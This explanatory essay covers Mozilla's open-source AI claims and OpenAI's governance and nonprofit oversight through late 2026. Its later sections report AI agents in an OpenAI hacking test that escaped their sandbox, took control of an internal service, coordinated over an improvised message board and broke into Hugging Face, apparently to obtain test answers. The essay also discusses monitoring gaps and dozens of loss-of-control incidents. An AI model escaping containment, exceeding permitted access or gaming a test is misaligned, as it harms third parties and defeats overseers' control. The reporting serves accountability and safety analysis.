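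SlashData blames the production gap on missing tools for hosting, updating and scaling. Large enterprises put closed models into production far more often than small businesses do, but company size makes almost no difference for open models. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would also put open models into production more often. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that developers who use both kinds experiment with an open model and then ship a closed one because it comes with a contract and support. Mozilla lists ready-made security and medical-privacy compliance among the advantages of closed models, and large companies presumably care about that more than small ones do.

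The survey offers very little evidence about trustworthiness. SlashData asked developers what they use and what gets in their way, but did not ask the people they use it on. Cost and privacy were the top two reasons for choosing a model, so a developer may choose an open model because it is cheap. The closest finding about trust is that 26% of 1,411 developers named "security, privacy, or compliance concerns" as a challenge, compared with 27% who named infrastructure costs and 17% who said performance was not good enough. But that category combines three different concerns, and a developer who fears a fine is not necessarily worried about harming anyone.

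Mozilla has also been a bit careless with its own numbers. In its July announcement, it refers to "950+ developers", which fits the professional subsample, not the whole survey. In the Mila announcement, it writes that only 53% of teams "ever reach production". The survey's overall figure was 51%, and it counted developers, not teams. It also recorded only whether they had reached production by May, so some of the others may do so later.

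### Control by the user and safety for everyone else

Suppose a landlord uses AI to screen tenants, a practice that one of Mozilla's grantees has investigated for bias. The landlord switches from a commercial service to an open model on an office computer. The landlord now pays less and has full control, and applicants gain some privacy because their bank statements no longer go to a screening company. But if the model unfairly rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, those people are no better off than before.

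They could even be worse off, because accountability gets harder. Mozilla's YouTube campaign could target one company that ran the algorithm and held the data. If ten thousand landlords each run their own altered copy of a model, campaigners have no single target to pressure, and a regulator would have to inspect the copies one by one. Mozilla meant its principles of agency and accountability to work together, but here giving landlords more agency makes them less accountable to others.

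Deliberate misuse is an even harder case. Someone who wants bomb-making instructions benefits from controlling the model, but the potential victims do not. Mozilla's usual answer is a 2023 joint statement with more than 1,800 signatories. It acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but adds that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Scrutiny helps with flaws that the person running the model wants to fix, but much less when that person intends to misuse it.

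Mozilla has since made a better argument, which its president, Mark Surman, summarised in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. It comes from a framework he wrote with researchers and others from industry and civil society. They argue that nobody can assess safety from the model alone, because the risk also depends on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it. This seems right, but it also weakens the case for ownership as a route to safety, since whoever runs a model locally decides which of these protections to use. The Mila software will let an organisation run "the models and controls it chooses". A careful hospital will choose strong controls that benefit its patients, but a fraudster will choose none.

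User control protects the user's own data and independence, but it protects third parties only if the user is conscientious or the law intervenes. Even users can get less protection than it seems to offer. Mozilla reports that when AI agents (programs that take actions on someone's behalf) ask for permission, users approve by default up to 93% of the time.

### Objections from Mozilla's own community

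Mozilla's advocacy matters a great deal if third parties have to rely on law and public pressure, but the Mozilla Foundation cut it back in November 2024. The Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff, or around 36 people according to TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*. Its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told employees that the advocacy and global programmes divisions were "no longer part of our structure" (Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*). Nine months earlier, Mozilla had credited its campaigns and advocacy in its progress report with mobilising more than 500,000 people.

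A Mozilla spokesperson, Brandon Borrman, replied that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was revisiting its approach. DIGIT, a technology news site, noted that he gave no specifics. OMG! Ubuntu (2024), a news site for Linux users, found it hard to tell whether the reply was sincere or spin. Mozilla has continued to take part in policy debates, for example through Surman's framework. That framework gives policymakers a vocabulary, which is quite different from organising the public against a particular company's product.

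Firefox users complained separately after Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive of the company that makes the browser, said in December 2025 that Firefox would become an "AI browser". One user quoted in Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* had gone back to Firefox because it was "the last AI-free browser". Mozilla quickly replied that all the AI features would be opt-in, as heise online's *Firefox* reported, and that users would be able to disable them all with what staff called the "AI kill switch".

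The off switch is a good answer for people who want no AI in their browser, and it fits the agency part of Mozilla's definition. Hidde, a blogger who used to work at Mozilla and still likes it, thought the switch didn't address his concern that Mozilla was too excited about a technology with built-in ethical problems. He asked for better defaults and clearer steps to reduce the risks, and an off switch provides neither for people who leave the AI on.

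## How a nonprofit controls a company: the structure of OpenAI

Mozilla wants people to own the AI they use, but OpenAI keeps its most capable models on its own computers, so its promise to benefit humanity depends much more on who controls the company. OpenAI has had three structures since 2015, all with a nonprofit in charge, but the nonprofit's powers and its claim on the profits have changed a great deal.

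### A charity without owners, 2015

The founders filed OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before they announced the organisation. The certificate created a "non-stock corporation", which has no shares, so nobody could buy control of it or collect a dividend.

If the directors strayed from the charity's purpose, it would mostly be up to a state attorney general to sue them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, because it operates and holds charitable assets there.

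The weakness of this structure was money, because OpenAI wanted far more computing power than its donors were paying for.

### The capped-profit company, 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own any returns above it. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so in TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could earn at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

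OpenAI expected the cap to limit what investors and staff received. In the announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, it predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed them, so most of the proceeds of AGI would belong to a charity.

The nonprofit also had strong formal control. OpenAI let only a minority of its directors hold a stake in the partnership at a time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against changing the structure, pointed out that the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above all other duties. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, except AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit could therefore decide that AGI should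 not be sold at all.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was entitled to do this, and Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

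The board could fire the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of an organisation with hardly anyone in it. Many employees also held equity they would soon be able to sell, so they had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

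The dismissal only weakly supports that conclusion, because the board gave almost no details of what Altman had done wrong. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had stopped the release of a plainly dangerous model and explained why.

### From the first plan to the 2025 agreements

Investors soon asked for a different structure. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit. Investors in two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

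In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business and a separate nonprofit do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. Campaigners objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California's attorney general that a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had "serious misconceptions" about its plans.

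Under the new structure, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in two documents known as the restructuring agreements. The more detailed of the two is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

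### Power over the company's board

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. The Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give these shares up.

Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the others need the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. At the closing, they could not have reached 90% without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so the threat is fairly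 weak for now, but it will grow if new share issues shrink the Foundation's stake.

A larger problem is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). To remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves.

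The restructuring agreements address the overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards in three ways. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to deliver.

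In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board to serve on the SSC. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

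### Power over safety decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. If delaying a model by three months would make it safer but cost the company $2 billion, they must ignore the loss to shareholders, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh.

That rule is strong, but a director could still argue that the company needs the $2 billion to pursue its mission. The rule also covers only safety and security, whereas under the 2019 structure the mission came first in everything. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

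The SSC is the Foundation's main means of overseeing how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's applicable risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The reach of this right is hard to judge from outside. The agreements tie it to the committee's earlier practice and to a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published. They mention halting a model's release but don't specify whether the committee must approve training the model or running it inside the company. A model can also do harm there, as OpenAI's July 2026 security incident showed. The agreements bar only the committee's chair from the company's board, so the committee's other members may have duties to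 both.

### Changes that need approval, and reports to the public

The company could weaken all of these powers if it were free to rewrite its own rules. It therefore needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its certificate that states the mission;
- agree to a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a category that typically includes a merger or takeover;
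- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for an existing class;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

OpenAI may attempt a stock-market listing in 2027. This is not on the list by name, but it could involve one of these changes. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

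The approval requirement protects the Foundation from the company, but the Foundation's own directors could still consent to a change that weakens it. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to the most serious changes, which include a change of control, a new mission for the company and a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The agreement does not include a veto, so an attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

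At least once a year, the company must also publish a report demonstrating its progress towards the mission, which is stricter than Delaware's rule for PBCs. The agreement does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could meet the wording by listing popular products. The attorneys general have a better source of information, because senior company staff must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year.

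The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore probably insist on having its own team test the company's models.

### What the nonprofit gets if OpenAI succeeds

Under the cap, the nonprofit was to receive little until investors had made very large returns, and everything beyond that point. It now owns about a quarter of the company regardless of how much investors make, and it holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says the warrant will bring "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

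A simplified example shows the difference. It assumes that investors put in $50 billion in total, all have the same cap, and collect everything until they reach it. It also assumes that OpenAI issues no new shares, so the Foundation keeps its 26%. It counts employees as investors and ignores the small ordinary stake, reportedly about 2%, that the nonprofit held before.

| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit's part, 10-fold cap | Nonprofit's part, 26% stake without the warrant |
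|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.5 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | Nothing | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $19.5 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With a 100-fold cap, investors can collect up to $5 trillion (100 × $50 billion). The nonprofit is better off with its 26% stake until the total reaches about $6.8 trillion, after which the cap is better. With a 10-fold cap, the crossover is about $680 billion. The real caps varied, and OpenAI has not published them all. If later investors had caps like those Altman described in 2021, the 10-fold column is probably more accurate.

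The warrant narrows the gap in the last two rows. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing, which implies a company worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring the company's value to $5 trillion. To match the 100-fold cap, the warrant would have to give the Foundation an additional 24% of the company at a value of $10 trillion, or 49% at $20 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

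According to a New York Times article on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025, plus rights to $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would mean it added about a fifth to the value of the stake. The $26.8 billion is a poor guide to what the warrant would pay after a twentyfold rise, because today's value allows for the chance that it never pays anything.

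### Was it a good trade?

OpenAI's main argument for the change is that it needs capital. Altman told employees in a letter that making its services widely available takes hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually take trillions. He argues that a cap on investors' returns made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is partly reasonable, since an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap. But investors would mind a high cap only if they thought returns could exceed it, and OpenAI had promised those excess returns to the public.

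The second argument is the endowment. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with one of the largest charitable fortunes in the world. As Taylor emphasised, it can start spending before AGI arrives instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. For anyone who thinks a multi-trillion-dollar OpenAI is unlikely, this may well be the better deal.

The deal is worse for the nonprofit in the situation it was founded for, where AGI does most economically valuable work. The company that controls AGI could then be worth far more than any company today, and the old structure would have sent most of that value to the nonprofit. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of its profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, along with much of its control. Two attorneys general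 reviewed the transaction, one with advice from an investment bank, so "theft" is a strong word. Still, without knowing the old profit caps and the terms of the warrant, outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair.

The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid bad news. If halting a release cut the share price by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $6.5 billion on paper at the closing valuation. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant adds an incentive to favour speed, because it pays nothing if a tenfold rise in the share price comes too late. The SSC must ignore shareholders' financial interests, but the charity is itself a shareholder, and its directors could easily tell themselves that a richer Foundation serves the mission.

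The last argument in favour is that everyone's duties are now clearer. OpenAI has made specific written commitments to the attorneys general, who can check each one. Previously, they would have had to prove a general breach of duty. Not For Private Gain accepts that this could mean more oversight in practice, and describes the outcome as a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a loss compared with the 2019 structure.

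Robert Weissman of Public Citizen is harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its judgement in 2023, and the way it lost supports his view more strongly than if it had never tried. The defeat also makes the 2019 structure look less impressive, since the nonprofit had more formal power then than it does now and still could not enforce its decision. A narrow veto over safety might be easier to use than the power to dismiss a popular chief executive, because staff can accept a delayed release without losing their leader or their shares, but directors must be willing to use it. If they are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint them will do little except protect them from other shareholders.

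### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees, is a PBC that no charity controls. To protect its mission, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a safety decision lowers the share price, whereas OpenAI's Foundation could lose billions. But the trust acts mainly through the directors it elects and has no equivalent of the SSC's right to halt a release. Its powers are also less secure in one respect, because a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, while OpenAI's shareholders cannot take away the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent.

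## How OpenAI's nonprofit control has worked since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation has had its current powers over the company since 28 October 2025. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can halt a model release. Most of what outsiders know about how the Foundation has used its powers comes from testimony in one trial, OpenAI's own account of a serious security failure, and campaigners who want the nonprofit to have more control.

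### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the controls have had an effect comes from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

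The committee probably has more influence than its two formal delays suggest, because a company that expects hard questions will try to answer them in advance. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee is also older than the restructuring, so one or both delays may have come before October 2025. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

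The scope of the SSC's approval right also remains unclear. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out which decisions the committee must approve. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

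### Part-time overseers with other interests

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff to read test results and question engineers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working on oversight of the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly to give out grants and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's releases.

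The committee may have unannounced help, since the company must lend the Foundation the staff it reasonably needs. But borrowed staff are a poor substitute for the Foundation's own, because an engineer who finds a reason to delay a launch would still report to a manager at the company that wants to launch.

The Foundation strengthened its board on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano. This gave it the second nonprofit-only director required by the restructuring agreements, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that campaigners published in October, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards and can outvote the other two.

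The criticism of the numbers is fair, but Christiano's vote should count for more on the SSC, where he is one of five if all four members from November 2025 stayed. The suspicion about motives is less persuasive, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a safety expert who didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was failing to control the risk.

Many of the other directors have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow quickly. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors who served before Christiano arrived:

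- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's services.

*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example is a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares in Cerebras. The report also puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

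A director's stake in one of OpenAI's customers or suppliers does not prove that a contract with that business was bad for OpenAI, or that the director took part in the decision. The more serious problem for safety is that the customer or supplier may lose money when OpenAI delays a model. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's own board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

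### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents taking an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. The timeline below follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day, 26 August.

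| Date in 2026 | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an automatic alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline |
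| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had taken place mainly between 11 and 13 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. Responders already knew that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and the tests resumed two days after they found a serious compromise. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

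OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, might also have helped, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means that OpenAI tested a very capable hacking model with weaker safeguards than it gives ordinary users. It had a reason to weaken them, because safeguards that block hacking would hide how well a model can hack, but that reason does not justify failing to monitor what the model was doing.

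The SSC's role before 19 July is unknown. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new controls. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. That seems unlikely, because the people leading the response in early July had not understood them. If nobody told the committee, its approval right could not have helped, however broad.

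The only power the committee is known to have used is delaying model releases, which Kolter testified about. The Hugging Face incident also fell outside that power, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident casts doubt on whether the company is following the rule that its directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The evidence for a breach is thin, because the rule applies to directors and nothing public suggests that a director made any of the decisions in the timeline. On-call staff probably misjudged a danger, which is different from a board putting shareholders first. But this also makes the rule look less valuable, because people several levels below the directors made the decisions that mattered.

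### The slowdown in August

OpenAI slowed down after the incident. It locked away the prototype, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and announced further changes on 18 August. By then it had concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe enough. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

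Delays like these are expensive, so they are decent evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They are weaker evidence of nonprofit control, because OpenAI announced the slowdown as a company decision and it is not known whether the SSC asked for it, approved it or merely heard about it.

OpenAI also missed its own deadlines for the Preparedness Framework, which it had promised to review at least once a year and to update before any model reached a critical level. Not For Private Gain points out that the latest version dated from April 2025 and set no safeguards for critical models, so OpenAI had to devise them after Astra had probably reached that level. The framework also did not mention the SSC's power under the restructuring agreements to stop a release.

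In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. In California, a company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to the public, whereas the older one also covers models used inside the company. OpenAI therefore accepted clear legal liability mainly for public use of its models, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

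### Musk v. Altman and who may sue

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, tried to get a court to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. The central claim at the trial in Oakland was breach of charitable trust. An organization that accepts money for a particular charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that OpenAI had instead pursued profit and dropped its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

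Altman rejected the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and repeated his argument about the need for capital, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the case narrow. SecurityWeek quotes her telling the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

Musk lost because he sued too late. A claim filed after the legal time limit fails whether or not the defendant did anything wrong, so the outcome doesn't settle whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, as Musk alleged. The trial was useful to everyone else mainly because Kolter, Taylor and Altman had to testify under oath.

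Few other people could bring a similar case. California's Corporations Code allows a suit over a breach of a charitable trust by the attorney general, the charity itself, its directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Other members of the public can't sue. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to sue over decisions they made, so enforcement still falls mostly to the attorneys general and depends on how much they know.

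### California's lawsuit and the other investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the company and the Foundation, which is supposed to oversee it.

The state claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety, breaking the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the way OpenAI develops models is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that many people share. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely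 foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, which partly supports his reply. But Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to a contractor's configuration mistakes and considers OpenAI's the most serious. Pusateri's reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public. That claim will depend partly on what counts as losing control of an agent and on which of the 80 incidents OpenAI should have disclosed.

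California could bring either of these claims against a company with no charitable mission. It may have chosen them for tactical reasons, because it is probably easier to prove that a public statement was misleading than to prove that directors secretly weighed shareholders' interests. As a result, the case may not test the most important promise in the restructuring agreements.

The state is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. That is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March, and the orders would matter much more, although a court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled.

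Federal politicians and regulators are also asking questions:

- On 31 July, Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman about the security of test environments and the limits of safeguards.
- On 10 August, other House members complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026).
- On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

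The House Oversight Committee had already opened an investigation in May, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before any stock-market listing. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its case. None of these investigations has produced a public finding about whether the Foundation controls the company.

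### Two scorecards and a missing report

Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements in September, shortly before Christiano joined the board.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds the shares that give it control; the SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors on both boards |
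| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; giving the Foundation enough staff; having mostly independent directors on the company's board |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Conflict-of-interest rules; a second nonprofit-only director; an annual report on the mission |

Even these critics did not find a clear breach. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that no public information contradicts OpenAI. Several commitments in the top row are also easy to keep, such as having headquarters in California and leaving the Charter online.

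*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent" and criticising the company for dissolving four safety teams in about two years. It is also less careful with its evidence. It relies on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission, which is weak evidence about the company's priorities. It also states that the Foundation must staff the SSC properly, but the agreements require the company to provide the staff.

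Both scorecards come from campaigners, and Not For Private Gain fought the restructuring from the start, so their judgements are worth checking. But most of the facts they use come from court records, the agreements and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI disagrees with them less about the facts than about what the facts mean. It presents the Hugging Face incident as a "warning shot" for the whole world, and its response as evidence that it takes the danger seriously. The campaigners see the incident as a preventable failure and ask what the nonprofit was doing at the time.

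OpenAI could answer much of this in its required annual report on progress towards the mission. It does not appear to have published the first one by early December 2026, more than a month after the anniversary of the restructuring. The delay matters mainly because Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had used its authority, how the company told the committee about incidents, and whether the promise to help a rival close to AGI still stands. Without the report, outsiders have to rely on what emerges in court.

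### Outside assessors inside the company

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its work from inside the company. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as "embedded" assessors. Before this, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do the embedded work and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timeline supports it.

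| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
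| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, past transcripts and safety documents |

The rules on publication are better than before. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the new terms, under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

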